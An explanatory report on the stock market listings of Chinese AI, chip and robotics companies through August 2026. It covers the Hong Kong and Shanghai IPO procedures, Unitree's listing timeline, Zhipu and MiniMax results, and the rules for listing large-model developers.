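# Chinese AI companies' stock market listings: who had listed, filed or was expected to by August 2026

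## How a Chinese company gets listed, step by step

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. The shares then trade on a stock exchange, where anyone with a suitable brokerage account can buy them. Many Chinese AI companies held IPOs in 2026, first in Hong Kong in January and then in both Hong Kong and Shanghai in July, and the press named many others that planned to follow. When a report says a company "plans an IPO", its shares may start trading the next week, or it may only have had a few meetings with a bank.

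Investment funds, insurers, pension funds and other institutions usually buy most of the shares in an IPO, and individuals buy the rest. Some buyers agree to a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell. The company receives money that it never has to repay, and its earlier investors gain a market where they can eventually sell their shares.

Loss-making AI companies particularly need that money. SiliconFlow, a Beijing company that runs AI models for customers and measures usage in tokens (the fragments of text that models process), applied to list in Hong Kong on 30 June 2026. Its accounts, as summarised in Cailianshe's *港股IPO周报* (2026), a weekly digest of Hong Kong offerings, show revenue of 55 million yuan in 2025 and a loss of about 345 million. The loss had roughly quadrupled in a year. Private investors can cover such losses for a while, but public markets have much more money to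 invest. Hong Kong and Shanghai both allow some unprofitable technology companies to list.

### The Hong Kong route

A Hong Kong listing starts with the A1 application, the formal request to list. An investment bank acting as sponsor prepares it with the company and guides it through the review. If the filing is public, the application proof, an incomplete draft prospectus, appears on the exchange's website. The draft does not commit the company to anything. Beijing Yunji Technology's *申請版本* ("application proof") opens with a warning that nobody yet knows whether an offering will take place.

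A company that files confidentially shows its draft to the regulators but not to the public. This option was long open only to biotech companies, specialist technology companies and companies seeking a secondary listing, according to RTHK's *HKEX expands confidential IPO filing option for all* (2026); others had to ask for a waiver. On 24 July 2026 the exchange opened it to every new applicant. Under the same reform, set out in HKEX's *Listing Framework Competitiveness Review* (2026), when the exchange returns an application as not substantially complete, it now names the advisers who prepared the papers and gives its reasons on its website.

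The exchange and the Securities and Futures Commission, Hong Kong's market regulator, both review the application. Under HKEX's *Joint Statement on Enhanced Timeframe for New Listing Application Process* (2024), each takes at most 40 business days, over no more than two rounds of comments, and the company and its sponsor need about 60 to respond. The law firm Cooley (2024) puts the total at 100 business days, or about five months. This timetable assumes the application is in good order. If serious concerns remain after the second round, the regulators set them out in a formal letter and the timetable no longer applies. Companies already listed on the mainland can go faster, with one round of comments and 30 business days, if they expect a market value of at least HK$10 billion and have a clean compliance record.

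A mainland company also needs clearance from the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC). Since 31 March 2023, the Hong Kong exchange has had to wait for this clearance before holding a listing hearing (Chan, 2026, *Clogged pipeline*). The length of this step is the hardest to estimate. In mid-2026, some applicants were still waiting for the CSRC when their applications were close to expiring. Roy Lo of the accounting firm SW Hong Kong told Chan that only two of the firm's 12 clients that had filed during the year had received clearance. Lo thought that developers of large AI models, robot makers and chip companies got it more easily than most.

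At the hearing, the exchange's Listing Committee decides whether to approve the company. If it does, the company publishes its prospectus, investors subscribe over a few days, and trading usually begins within about two weeks. In the week from 29 June to 5 July 2026, Cailianshe counted 24 companies that filed, one that passed its hearing, 16 that took subscriptions and eight that began trading. News of a Hong Kong IPO could refer to any of these four stages.

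Until 21 August 2026, a listing application lapsed six months after the date on its form. The exchange then extended this to 12 months, under a three-year waiver that also covers applications still valid on that day. The extension is automatic, but HKEX's *The Exchange to Extend Validity Period of New Listing Applications* (2026) lists exceptions. An application does not qualify if the regulators have suspended their review or sent a letter of major concerns, unless the company settles the matter within the first six months. If a change of sponsor obliges the company to refile, an extended application ends the same day. If none of these exceptions applies, an application filed in March 2026 lapses in March 2027 instead of September 2026.

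When a prospectus lapses, the company has to update its financial figures and apply again. This is more an inconvenience than a judgment on the company. Lo told Chan that many companies now trading had let a prospectus lapse before they listed.

### The Shanghai route

A Shanghai listing also requires two approvals, but in the opposite order, with the exchange deciding first and the CSRC last. Before applying, a company goes through a long stage that leaves public records.

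The company first hires a securities firm to review its accounts, ownership and legal history. If both sides want to continue, they sign a tutoring agreement, which the firm registers with the CSRC's local office. Tutoring is compulsory preparation for being a listed company. The firm instructs the company's leaders, looks for problems that would hold up an application, and files progress reports. According to one such report on the robot maker Unitree, the firm worked with management on which projects the money raised should pay for (Qingyun, 2025, *宇树科技推进 IPO 筹备工作,更名为“宇树科技股份有限公司*). Unitree's tutoring took about four months. When tutoring is finished, the CSRC changes the company's status on its website to "guidance acceptance".

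The application then goes to the Shanghai Stock Exchange, and most AI companies apply to its STAR Market, the board for technology companies. Some applicants first go through a pre-review, in which the exchange reads the application and asks questions before formally accepting it. Pre-review is meant to protect the technical and commercial secrets of innovative companies, according to the *China Securities Journal*'s coverage of Unitree, *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至* (Zhang, 2026). Once the exchange accepts the application, the draft prospectus becomes public. The exchange then asks any further questions before its listing committee votes.

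An on-site inspection can interrupt the process. The Securities Association of China draws some applicants by lot for inspection. It drew Unitree on 1 April 2026, 12 days after the exchange accepted the company's application, RobotToday reported.

After the committee approves the offering, the company must still register it with the CSRC before selling shares. The registration is valid for 12 months, according to China Daily's *Unitree gets regulatory nod for landmark IPO* (2026), so a Shanghai company can have every approval and still see its registration expire before it sells. The sale itself is short, and Unitree took 19 days from prospectus to first trade.

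### Five statuses and what proves them

Five words are enough to place a company on either route.

| Status | Meaning | Proof in Hong Kong | Proof in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | The shares are trading | A stock code with a market price | A stock code with a market price |
| Approved | The exchange and the CSRC have both cleared the listing, but trading has not begun | A successful Listing Committee hearing, since CSRC clearance has to come first | The CSRC's registration decision |
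| Filed | A formal application is with the exchange | The application proof on the exchange's website; for a confidential filing, a company statement or press reports | The exchange's notice of acceptance |
| Preparing | Work has begun, but the company has filed nothing | Named banks or auditors, or a restructuring for the purpose | The tutoring registration on the CSRC's website; failing that, named banks or auditors, or a restructuring |
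| Reported | Unnamed sources are the only evidence | Press reports | Press reports |

The filed and approved stages are the hardest to tell apart. A company listing in Hong Kong still counts as filed if it has CSRC clearance but has not had its hearing, as does one listing in Shanghai that has had its committee vote but not its CSRC registration. A detailed prospectus doesn't show that a company has been approved. Unitree's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), published a week before the company's committee meeting, states on its cover that it has no legal force for issuing shares. A company whose Hong Kong application lapses counts as preparing until it refiles.

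The evidence that a company is "preparing" to list varies in strength. Hiring a bank is a private arrangement that may amount to a few weeks of due diligence. Either side can end it, and the public often learns of it from anonymous sources. Tutoring registration means that the company and a securities firm have signed a contract and told the regulator, which has published the date and the firm's name. *Chinese Robotics Startup Unitree Redies for Stock Market Listing* (Liao, 2025) reported that Unitree had begun tutoring, and any reader could check this on the CSRC's website. *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO* (JRJ, 2026) relied on an unnamed source, who said that a bank was doing due diligence on the model developer DeepSeek but that no tutoring agreement had been signed. *消息称DeepSeek已聘请中信证券进行上市辅导，冲刺IPO* (Yang, 2026) points out that a company on the mainland normally has to register its tutoring before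 it can apply to list. Registration does not set a date for the application.

Confidential filings in Hong Kong are hard to verify because the exchange does not publish the drafts or confirm companies' names. In 2025, Reuters' *Hong Kong allowing listing applicants more privacy sparks wave of confidential filings* reported that the robotaxi companies Pony AI and WeRide had filed this way, citing two people who were not authorized to speak to the press. Both companies declined to comment, and the exchange would not give the total number of such filings. Unless the company makes an announcement, or a listed parent makes one for its own shareholders, press reports are the only evidence available until the company has passed its hearing. About half of the biotech and specialist technology companies that could file confidentially were doing so in 2025, a lawyer told the South China Morning Post.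 Press reports alone support saying only that a company has "filed, according to press reports", and a company's absence from the exchange's website does not show that it hasn't filed.

### A worked example: Unitree in Shanghai

Unitree, founded in Hangzhou in 2016, makes four-legged and humanoid robots. It was profitable before it applied to list, which is not typical of AI companies, but it went through every stage of the Shanghai route, and the dates of nearly all of them are known.

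| Date | Step | Days since previous step | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July 2025 | CITIC Securities submits the tutoring registration | – | Preparing |
| 18 July 2025 | The CSRC publishes it | 10 | Preparing |
| 17 November 2025 | The press reports the end of tutoring | 122 | Preparing |
| 20 March 2026 | The exchange accepts the application | 123 | Filed |
| 25 May 2026 | The exchange calls the committee meeting | 66 | Filed |
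| 1 June 2026 | The listing committee approves | 7 | Filed |
| 2 July 2026 | The CSRC registers the offering | 31 | Approved |
| 31 July 2026 | Unitree publishes its prospectus for investors | 29 | Approved |
| 5 August 2026 | Institutions bid on the price | 5 | Approved |
| 10 August 2026 | Subscription | 5 | Approved |
| 12 August 2026 | Successful subscribers pay | 2 | Approved |
| 19 August 2026 | First day of trading | 7 | Listed |

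The whole process took 407 days, 152 of them after the exchange accepted the application. The Chinese press emphasized the 73 days between acceptance and the committee's vote, a record pace according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). That figure excludes the pre-review, in which Unitree answered two rounds of questions (Global Times, 2026). Formal acceptance came four months after Caixin's *Robot-Maker Unitree Steps Closer to China IPO* (2025) reported that tutoring had ended. Unitree had said in September 2025 that it expected to apply between October and December, so an outsider watching the exchange's website that winter could easily have concluded that the plan had stalled.

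The CSRC registered Unitree's IPO 104 days after the application was accepted, according to the Hangzhou government's *Unitree IPO a boost to robotics sector* (2026). Unitree opened the sale four weeks later, although it could have taken up to a year. The timetable that Unitree (2026) published on 31 July set a date for each step and allowed only professional institutions to bid on the price. Most of these institutions needed average holdings of at least 60 million yuan in Shanghai-listed shares.

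On 5 August, 367 institutions bid between 15.20 and 154.88 yuan a share. CITIC excluded the invalid bids and roughly the top 3 per cent of the rest, then agreed with Unitree on a price of 150.80 yuan. At that price, the issue of 40.4 million new shares, equal to 10 per cent of the enlarged company, raises 6.10 billion yuan before costs and 5.92 billion after them (Unitree, 2026). The company had asked for only 4.20 billion, nearly half of it for research on AI models for its robots.

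The price was high by ordinary measures. It valued Unitree at 219 times its 2025 net profit, against an average of 39 for listed companies in its official industry class, general equipment manufacturing. That made the whole company worth about 61 billion yuan, nearly five times the post-money valuation (the value including the new investment) of 12.7 billion in its last private round, in June 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 net profit before one-off items fell by 53 per cent on the year before, as research and marketing costs rose, Zhang reported. Institutions with valid bids still asked for 2,618 times the shares available to them, though bidders pay nothing until they receive an allocation, which makes it easy to ask for too many.

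A fifth of the shares went to selected investors with long lock-ups. These included three portfolios of the national social security fund, investment arms of state-owned energy and telecoms companies, and a vehicle linked to the internet company Tencent. DeepSeek bought shares for 141 million yuan and may not sell them for three years, according to the allotment notice in the China Securities Journal (2026). Individuals who subscribed through the exchange could sell from the first morning of trading. Institutions in the ordinary tranche had to keep a tenth of their shares for six months.

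Even after approval, the listing was not certain. Unitree warned investors that the exchange still had to admit the shares to trading after the sale, and that subscribers would get their money back with interest if the exchange refused.

On 19 August Unitree became the first humanoid robot maker to list on the mainland market, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). Its shares opened at 1,100 yuan, up 629 per cent, the gain reported in Caixin's *Chinese Robot-Maker Unitree Soars 629% in Shanghai Debut* (2026). They closed up a little over 460 per cent, according to Gordon's *Unitree, famous for its dancing robots, surges by 460%* (2026). Gordon's valuation of $66 billion fits the opening price, but the company was worth nearer $50 billion at the close.

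A first-day jump like this is weaker evidence about a company than it seems. Gordon notes that mainland regulators try to hold down IPO prices to protect small investors, so popular shares tend to jump when trading starts. Supply was also tight, because lock-ups left only about 7 per cent of Unitree's shares free to trade that day. By 9 October 2026 the price on Google Finance was 432 yuan, about 60 per cent below the opening trade but still almost three times the IPO price.

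## AI companies already listed by the end of August 2026

The group of listed companies that Unitree joined had been growing since December 2025. The ten largest or best known are below, in order of their first day of trading.

| Company | Business | Exchange and first day | Money raised | First-day change | Latest market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | AI chips | Shanghai, 5 December 2025 | 8.0 billion yuan ($1.1 billion) | +425% | – |
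| MetaX | AI chips | Shanghai, 17 December 2025 | 4.2 billion yuan ($0.6 billion) | +693% | About 400 billion yuan (13 July) |
| Biren | AI chips | Hong Kong, 2 January 2026 | HK$5.6 billion ($0.7 billion) | +76% | – |
| Iluvatar CoreX | AI chips | Hong Kong, 8 January 2026 | HK$3.7 billion ($0.5 billion) | +8% | – |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | AI models | Hong Kong, 8 January 2026 | HK$4.35 billion ($0.6 billion) | +13% | About HK$460 billion (18 August) |
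| MiniMax | AI models | Hong Kong, 9 January 2026 | HK$4.8 billion ($0.6 billion) | +109% | About HK$110 billion (31 August) |
| Luxshare | Electronics | Hong Kong, 9 July 2026 | $3.1 billion | −9% | – |
| CXMT | Memory chips | Shanghai, 27 July 2026 | At least $8.6 billion | +466% | About 3.3 trillion yuan (27 July) |
| Zhongji Innolight | Optical parts | Hong Kong, 30 July 2026 | HK$53.4 billion ($6.8 billion) | −2% | – |
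| Unitree | Robots | Shanghai, 19 August 2026 | 6.1 billion yuan ($0.9 billion) | +460% | About 340 billion yuan (19 August) |

The values for MetaX, Zhipu and MiniMax are estimated by multiplying a recent share price by the approximate number of shares. Luxshare and Innolight were already listed in Shenzhen, and the sums here cover only their Hong Kong share sales.

### What counts as an AI company

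Press counts of AI listings often include companies that neither train models nor write software. Hong Kong Commercial Daily's *【AI琪遇記】一周15家公司港交所上市 AI產業佔三分之二* reported that 15 companies listed in Hong Kong in the second week of July 2026, two-thirds of them related to AI. Its definition covers the whole supply chain, so a company that makes parts for data centres can qualify.

The total raised depends heavily on which companies count as AI companies. The ten in the table raised about $23.5 billion, but the three hardware suppliers, CXMT, Innolight and Luxshare, raised $18.5 billion of that, or nearly four-fifths. The four designers of AI chips raised more than half of the remaining $5 billion or so. Zhipu and MiniMax, the only two model developers, raised about $1.2 billion, or 5 per cent of the total. Unitree is harder to classify because it sells robots but also develops AI models for them.

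The broad definition suits an investor who wants to know where money from the AI boom is going. *AI and robotics drive an IPO boom in China* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press wire story, reports that IPOs and secondary listings in Hong Kong and Shanghai had raised more than $54 billion by the end of August, against about $46 billion in all of 2025. The eight companies above that listed in 2026 account for about 40 per cent of the 2026 total. But for judging the prospects of another model developer, such as Moonshot or DeepSeek, only Zhipu and MiniMax are close precedents.

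Smaller AI companies also listed. The software maker Nuobikan joined the Hong Kong exchange on 23 December 2025, and its shares had gained more than 360 per cent by the end of that month, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI startups beat Silicon Valley to the public markets*.

### Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, develops the GLM series of language models. It sold 37.4 million shares at HK$116.20 each, valuing the company at about $6.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chinese startup Z.ai seeks $560M raise in Hong Kong IPO listing* (2025). It planned to spend 70 per cent of the proceeds on research and development. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu had revenue of $27.2 million and lost ten times that amount. The US Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist early in 2025, which makes it harder for the company to buy advanced chips.

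Investors took all the shares, and the offering raised HK$4.35 billion (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI, chip firms are driving an onshore IPO rebound*, 2026). The shares rose a fairly modest 13 per cent on their first day.

MiniMax, a Shanghai company, had a much stronger debut the next day. It develops language, video and speech models, and Disney and Warner were suing it for copyright infringement over its video generator, Hailuo AI. The Decoder reported that MiniMax hoped to raise up to $539 million and already had orders for several times the shares on offer. MiniMax priced the shares at HK$165, enlarged the sale and raised about $620 million. The shares closed at HK$345 on the first day, more than double the offer price.

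Both companies published their first half-year results as listed companies in late August, MiniMax on the 26th and Zhipu on the 31st. *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%* (Bu, 2026) gives the main figures for MiniMax, and *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* (Li, 2026) gives those for Zhipu.

| | Zhipu, first half 2025 | Zhipu, first half 2026 | MiniMax, first half 2025 | MiniMax, first half 2026 |
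|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191 million yuan | 954 million yuan | $30 million | $117 million |
| Share from cloud and developer services | 15% | 87% | 30% | 63% |
| Gross margin | 50% | 26% | 12% | 18% |
| Research and development | About 1.6 billion yuan | 2.13 billion yuan | About $124 million | $297 million |
| Net loss | 2.36 billion yuan | 2.07 billion yuan | $402 million | $358 million |
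| Adjusted net loss | 1.75 billion yuan | 1.96 billion yuan | About $139 million | $293 million |

Each company had more revenue in these six months than in all of 2025. A year earlier, Zhipu mostly installed models on its customers' own servers, one project at a time. By 2026, most of its revenue came from its API (application programming interface), which lets customers' software send requests to models on Zhipu's servers. Customers pay by the token. Token use rose more than 40-fold between the start of the year and the end of August, even though Zhipu roughly doubled its average API price over the same period.

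MiniMax made a similar shift. It used to earn most of its revenue from consumer products such as Hailuo. Sales of those products doubled, but sales to developers and businesses grew eightfold and overtook them. Customers outside mainland China still accounted for 61 per cent of its revenue.

Net loss fell at both companies, but adjusted net loss, which leaves out items such as staff share awards, rose by 12 per cent at Zhipu and more than doubled at MiniMax. MiniMax also excludes listing costs and changes in the book value of certain financial liabilities. The excluded items added about $263 million to its net loss in the first half of 2025 but only about $65 million in the first half of 2026, so its net loss fell even though the business itself was losing money faster.

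Annualised revenue looks much better than the half-year accounts. Zhipu told investors that its August revenue, scaled up to a year, came to about $1.6 billion. Multiplying one week's revenue by 52, a method that STAR Market Daily's *智谱业绩会* (2026) called aggressive, gave more than $2 billion. Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss* (2026) reported that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave an annualised figure of more than $800 million for August. The $1.6 billion figure implies that Zhipu took in about $133 million in August alone, nearly as much as in the whole first half. If that is right, the half-year accounts were already badly out of date when they appeared. But it is one month's revenue, reported by management, in a market where customers can change supplier quickly.

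Even at August's annualised revenue, neither company would break even without better margins. At its first-half gross margin, Zhipu would earn about 1.4 billion yuan of gross profit in six months, two-thirds of what it spent on research. MiniMax's gross profit would cover about a quarter of its research spending. Margins may well improve, since Zhipu says its computing cost per token fell by about 80 per cent from the start of the year and the gross margin of its API business rose from roughly zero to 25 per cent.

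Whether that can continue is disputed. Li Di, founder of the AI company Nextie, said in Beijing Business Today's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026) that the two companies had returned to the familiar economics of cloud computing. Serving one more user costs an ordinary app almost nothing, but every token a model produces uses chips and electricity. Yicai's *期内亏损收窄* (2026) reported that Liu Debing, Zhipu's chairman, expects the price of a given level of ability to keep falling, but thinks models that can do new kinds of work will still sell at a premium. On that view, Zhipu has to keep spending heavily on research just to maintain its prices.

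Share prices changed far more than the companies' financial results. Zhipu's rose from its offer price of HK$116.20 to a peak of HK$2,980, almost 26 times as high. On 22 June, when the company's market value was above one trillion Hong Kong dollars, Caixin asked in a headline whether the valuation of this "Chinese Anthropic" was sustainable. MiniMax's shares had peaked earlier, at HK$1,330 in March.

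By 18 August Zhipu's shares were more than 60 per cent below their high and MiniMax's more than 78 per cent. That morning Zhipu fell by almost 17 per cent and touched HK$1,000, while MiniMax fell 12 per cent to HK$293. Yicai's *港股“大模型双雄”股价下跌* (2026) linked Zhipu's fall to its GLM-5.3 model, released four days earlier. Investors had hoped for a larger flagship and got a better-trained version of the previous one, at a price well above DeepSeek's. Some may also have sold because they were nervous about the coming results.

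Yicai's broader explanation matters more for companies still waiting to list. In January, investors paid extra for shares in Zhipu and MiniMax because they were the only Chinese model developers available to buy. By August, new models were appearing almost every week, Moonshot and StepFun were preparing to list in Hong Kong, and OpenAI and Anthropic had filed in the United States.

Lost scarcity can't be the full explanation, though, because MiniMax then recovered. Its shares gained more than 51 per cent in August, JRJ's *港股收评* (2026) reported, while the Hang Seng Tech Index of Hong Kong technology shares lost over 4 per cent. On 31 August alone, MiniMax rose by 16 per cent and Zhipu by more than 9 per cent. Zhipu's results came out after the close, so they did not cause its rise. According to Zeng's *8月行情收官！港股市场窄幅震荡，MiniMax突然拉升收盘涨超16%* (2026), it was due to join the MSCI China index that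 evening. Funds that track an index have to buy the companies in it.

MiniMax shares ended August at roughly HK$350, about twice their offer price and a quarter of their March high. Zhipu shares traded at more than eight times their offer price even at their 18 August low. Both companies also planned to list in Shanghai.

### The chip designers

Four designers of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run most AI models, listed within five weeks of each other. US export controls keep Nvidia's best GPUs out of China, which gives domestic designers both a market and political backing. According to Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*, companies that replace restricted foreign technology tend to list on the mainland first. Moore Threads and MetaX did so, but Biren and Iluvatar CoreX listed in Hong Kong.

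Shares rose far more on their first day of trading on the mainland than in Hong Kong. Moore Threads rose 425 per cent, from an offer price of 114.28 yuan to 600.50 yuan, and MetaX rose 693 per cent, from 104.66 yuan to 829.90 yuan. In Hong Kong, Biren rose 76 per cent, from HK$19.60 to HK$34.46, and Iluvatar rose 8 per cent from an offer price of HK$144.60. All four companies were losing money when they listed, and nothing in their businesses explains such a wide gap. The lower offer prices that mainland regulators encourage are a more likely cause.

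Some early gains in Shanghai lasted. Hong Kong Commercial Daily reported in a headline that MetaX was again trading above 1,000 yuan on 13 July. Shares received in the offering were then worth more than nine times the original stake. An investor who bought at the end of the first day had made about 20 per cent in seven months, at considerable risk. Biren's shares also remained volatile, rising by more than 18 per cent on 31 August.

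### The July offerings

Most of the companies that listed in July were hardware makers, and the month started badly for them. Luxshare, one of Apple's largest suppliers, began trading in Hong Kong on 9 July after raising about $3.1 billion, at that point the city's largest offering of the year. Its shares closed at HK$57.35, down more than 9 per cent.

Chan (2026) reported in *Hong Kong small-cap IPOs struggle as market chases megadeals like Zhipu AI* that five of the 13 companies that had debuted that week fell below their offer prices on the first day. Rigol Technologies, which makes electronic measuring instruments, and Beijing TRT Healthcare each lost over 30 per cent. Of the other eight, a snack company doubled at the opening and the rest gained less than 10 per cent. By the Friday, 15 companies had listed that week.

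Steven Leung of the brokerage UOB Kay Hian told Chan that part of the trouble came from companies already on the market. Six-month lock-ups from the winter listings were ending, and many AI companies were rushing to sell more shares to selected investors through placements. Zhipu's placement in July raised about HK$31.4 billion at HK$1,588 a share, Li reported. That was seven times what its IPO had brought in, and about $900 million more than Luxshare raised. Zhipu was competing for the same money as smaller companies trying to list that month.

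CXMT had no such difficulty in Shanghai. Founded in 2016, it is the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers, phones and the servers that run AI models. Demand from AI raised its revenue by more than 700 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, to 50.8 billion yuan. Unlike Zhipu and MiniMax, it is profitable, and it forecast a net profit of 50 to 57 billion yuan for the first half.

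Sources differ on how much CXMT raised. ABC News gives the final sum as more than $8.6 billion, or about 58 billion yuan, while Xinhua's *China's memory chipmaker CXMT surges 531 pct in record-breaking debut* (2026) put expected total proceeds above 66 billion yuan. The difference of close to 15 per cent may reflect an over-allotment option, which is usually that size and lets the banks sell extra shares when demand is strong, but neither outlet explains it. Either figure is about twice the 29.5 billion yuan CXMT had originally planned to raise.

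On 27 July CXMT's shares opened 472 per cent above the offer price, were up 531 per cent at midday and closed up 466 per cent. Investors traded 122 billion yuan of them in the morning. At the opening price CXMT was worth more than 3.3 trillion yuan, the most of any company on the mainland market. The offer price had valued it at under 600 billion yuan, or about five or six times its annualised expected first-half profit, which made a large jump close to certain. Even after the jump the shares cost roughly 30 times annualised profit, a far lower multiple than investors later paid for Unitree. The risk is that memory prices will fall back and reduce CXMT's profits.

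Innolight listed in Hong Kong three days later. It makes optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back so that servers in a data centre can exchange data over fibre. The company had planned to raise about $8 billion. It priced its shares at HK$980 and raised HK$53.41 billion ($6.81 billion), according to TechNode's *Zhongji Innolight raises $6.8 billion in Hong Kong IPO* (2026). That was still Hong Kong's largest listing in seven years.

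Innolight's Hong Kong shares ended their first day 2 per cent below the offer price, while its existing Shenzhen shares fell by nearly 9 per cent (Yap, 2026, *Chinese optical parts maker Zhongji Innolight makes lacklustre trading debut*). Innolight and Luxshare already had shares trading in Shenzhen, so their Hong Kong offer prices could not be far below the Shenzhen prices, and new shareholders had little protection when the sector fell. CXMT had no earlier market price to limit its offer price in this way, so the first-day results from July are a poor guide to which of the companies investors preferred.

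### How small investors fared

Brokers and newspapers usually measure retail demand by the oversubscription multiple, which is the number of shares retail investors applied for divided by the number available to them. In Hong Kong in January, the multiple was about 2,350 for Biren, 1,840 for MiniMax and 1,160 for Zhipu. Despite heavy demand for all three, first-day gains ranged from 13 per cent at Zhipu to 109 per cent at MiniMax.

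Borrowing inflates these multiples. Hong Kong investors can take margin loans from brokers to apply for many more shares than their own cash would cover, hoping for a larger allotment. The loans last only a few days, but investors may owe interest on the full amount even if their allotment is tiny. A small first-day gain may not cover that interest, and a fall in the share price would add to their losses.

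Such orders don't guarantee that a company will list. Investors using margin loans at 17 brokers applied for 6,370 times the shares available to retail investors in Yongkang, a container-terminal operator with no connection to AI. Chan reported that the company called off its listing five days before trading was due to begin.

Investors borrowed HK$55.99 billion in margin loans to bid for shares in Innolight's retail offering, which was only 9.17 times oversubscribed, TechNode reported. The multiple was low mostly because the sale was large. If individuals were offered a tenth of the shares, as is common in Hong Kong, their portion was worth about HK$5.3 billion, and loans could account for nearly all the orders. The amount borrowed is therefore a better sign of small investors' exposure. On 30 July, the day Innolight closed below its offer price, CNA published a story headlined *China's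 AI IPO wave fuels retail frenzy as investors anticipate more listings* (2026).

In Shanghai, where individuals do much of the trading, investors who received shares at the offer price did well. Those who received CXMT shares had more than five times their money by the end of the first day. Offerings earlier in the year had encouraged people to expect such gains. By late June, shares in SJ Semiconductor had risen more than eightfold from their offer price and those in Semight Instruments nearly 28-fold, AsiaOne reported. But there were so many applicants that most people could only buy once trading had begun, at the higher price.

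Those later buyers bore most of the losses. By 18 August, someone who bought Zhipu at its peak had lost about two-thirds of their money, while someone who subscribed in January still had more than eight times their original stake. Institutions that took part in Zhipu's July placement were also down by more than a third at that day's low. Someone who bought MiniMax at its March high had lost nearly three-quarters by the end of August, even after that month's recovery. Unitree's shares fell more than 40 per cent from their first-day peak in nine days.

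## Listing in Hong Kong or in Shanghai

When Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, Shanghai had no detailed rules for loss-making model developers. It published some in June, so later companies have been able to choose between the two cities. Hong Kong tests them mainly on value and revenue, which a company can check for itself. Shanghai also sets a minimum value, but its reviewers judge the company's technology and how widely customers use it. The CSRC can stop a listing in either city.

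### Shanghai's rules for model developers

Most of the STAR Market's listing standards require profit or substantial revenue, but the fifth requires neither. In June 2025 the CSRC decided to open the fifth standard to more industries, including AI. On 17 June 2026 the Shanghai Stock Exchange explained how developers of large models could use the standard in its Guideline No. 10 (*上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号*).

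A company using the fifth standard needs an expected market value of at least 4 billion yuan (about $591 million), according to Shen's *Shanghai charts IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US*. Guideline No. 10 adds no other financial threshold. However, the applicant must already have released a large model, and at least one of its models must have reached "large-scale application", according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's English announcement, *SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set* (2026). The exchange treats wide use as evidence that the business can work commercially. Both general-purpose and single-industry models qualify.

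The company must also have made a breakthrough in core technology and hold a clear lead over its competitors, or be leading a national AI project. The guideline lists the evidence that belongs in the prospectus:

- On technology, the company describes the size and complexity of its models, their abilities, robustness and safety, and any advances in agents or in models that handle images and sound. It gives its rankings over the past year in the main Chinese and foreign evaluations, and explains how it obtains and manages data.
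- On use, it gives the number of users or devices at the end of the accounting period, the recent volume of requests to its models, its download rankings in the main AI communities, and examples of customers using the models in real work.

The guideline sets no threshold for any of these items, such as how many users amount to "large-scale application" or how high a model must rank, so a company can't be sure that it qualifies before it applies. The download rankings favour developers that release their models for anyone to download. A column in DoNews' *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026) called the criteria tailor-made for DeepSeek, which releases its models this way.

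Other articles also require the company to rank near the top of its industry, have a definite plan for making money, and hold the government approvals needed to offer its models to the public. If it does business abroad, it must comply with the rules on exporting technology and data. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's drafting note, *《上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号——人工智能大模型企业适用科创板第五套上市标准》起草说明*, adds that reviewers will give significant weight to backing from experienced professional investors. Dropping the revenue test therefore helps a handful of leading developers much more than it helps the many small ones.

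### Hong Kong's Chapter 18C

Hong Kong's equivalent is Chapter 18C of the exchange's listing rules, which took effect on 31 March 2023. HKEX's *Listing of Specialist Technology Companies* names the five industries the chapter covers: next-generation information technology, advanced hardware and software, advanced materials, new energy and environmental protection, and new food and agriculture technologies.

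The chapter divides applicants by revenue. A company that had revenue of at least HK$250 million in its latest audited year counts as commercial and needs a market value of at least HK$4 billion when it lists. A company with less revenue is pre-commercial and needs at least HK$8 billion. The minimum market values used to be HK$6 billion and HK$10 billion, according to Cooley's *HKEX relaxes listing rules for specialist technology companies and despac transactions* (2024). The reduction ends on 31 August 2027, so a company that plans to list late that year may have to meet the higher figures.

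Applicants must also devote a minimum share of their spending to research. The exchange lowered that share for some pre-commercial companies before the chapter took effect, according to Charltons' *New HKEX Listing Regime for Specialist Technology Companies Launches 31 March 2023* (2023). Applicants normally also need substantial investment from experienced outside investors.

The route soon became popular with AI companies. Zhipu, MiniMax, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX all used it, according to *Tech pioneers flocking to Hong Kong thanks to revamped listing rules* (Ng, 2026). Ng counts a further six Chapter 18C listings in the first quarter of 2026, compared with five in all of 2025.

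Until July 2026, a technology company that could pass the Hong Kong exchange's ordinary financial tests had to list under them. HKEX's *Exchange Publishes Consultation Conclusions on Proposals to Enhance Listing Competitiveness* (2026) removed that rule on 24 July. A company that passes the ordinary tests can now choose Chapter 18C without needing the outside investors or prospectus-cover warning required of other Chapter 18C companies. This suits model developers, whose revenue can outgrow the "specialist" category while they are still preparing to list. A company already under review can switch routes without filing again.

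Every applicant has been able to file confidentially since the same reform, and the exchange now calls this "non-public filing". A company that files this way doesn't have to publish anything until it has passed its hearing, according to Charltons' *Revised HKEX Listing Rules Take Effect on 24 July 2026* (2026). The exchange can no longer make a company publish its draft if news of the filing leaks. A company that wants to interest investors early can publish its latest draft voluntarily, with a warning that publication doesn't mean approval. For a model developer, the main benefit is that competitors don't see its accounts, customers and computing costs until shortly before the sale.

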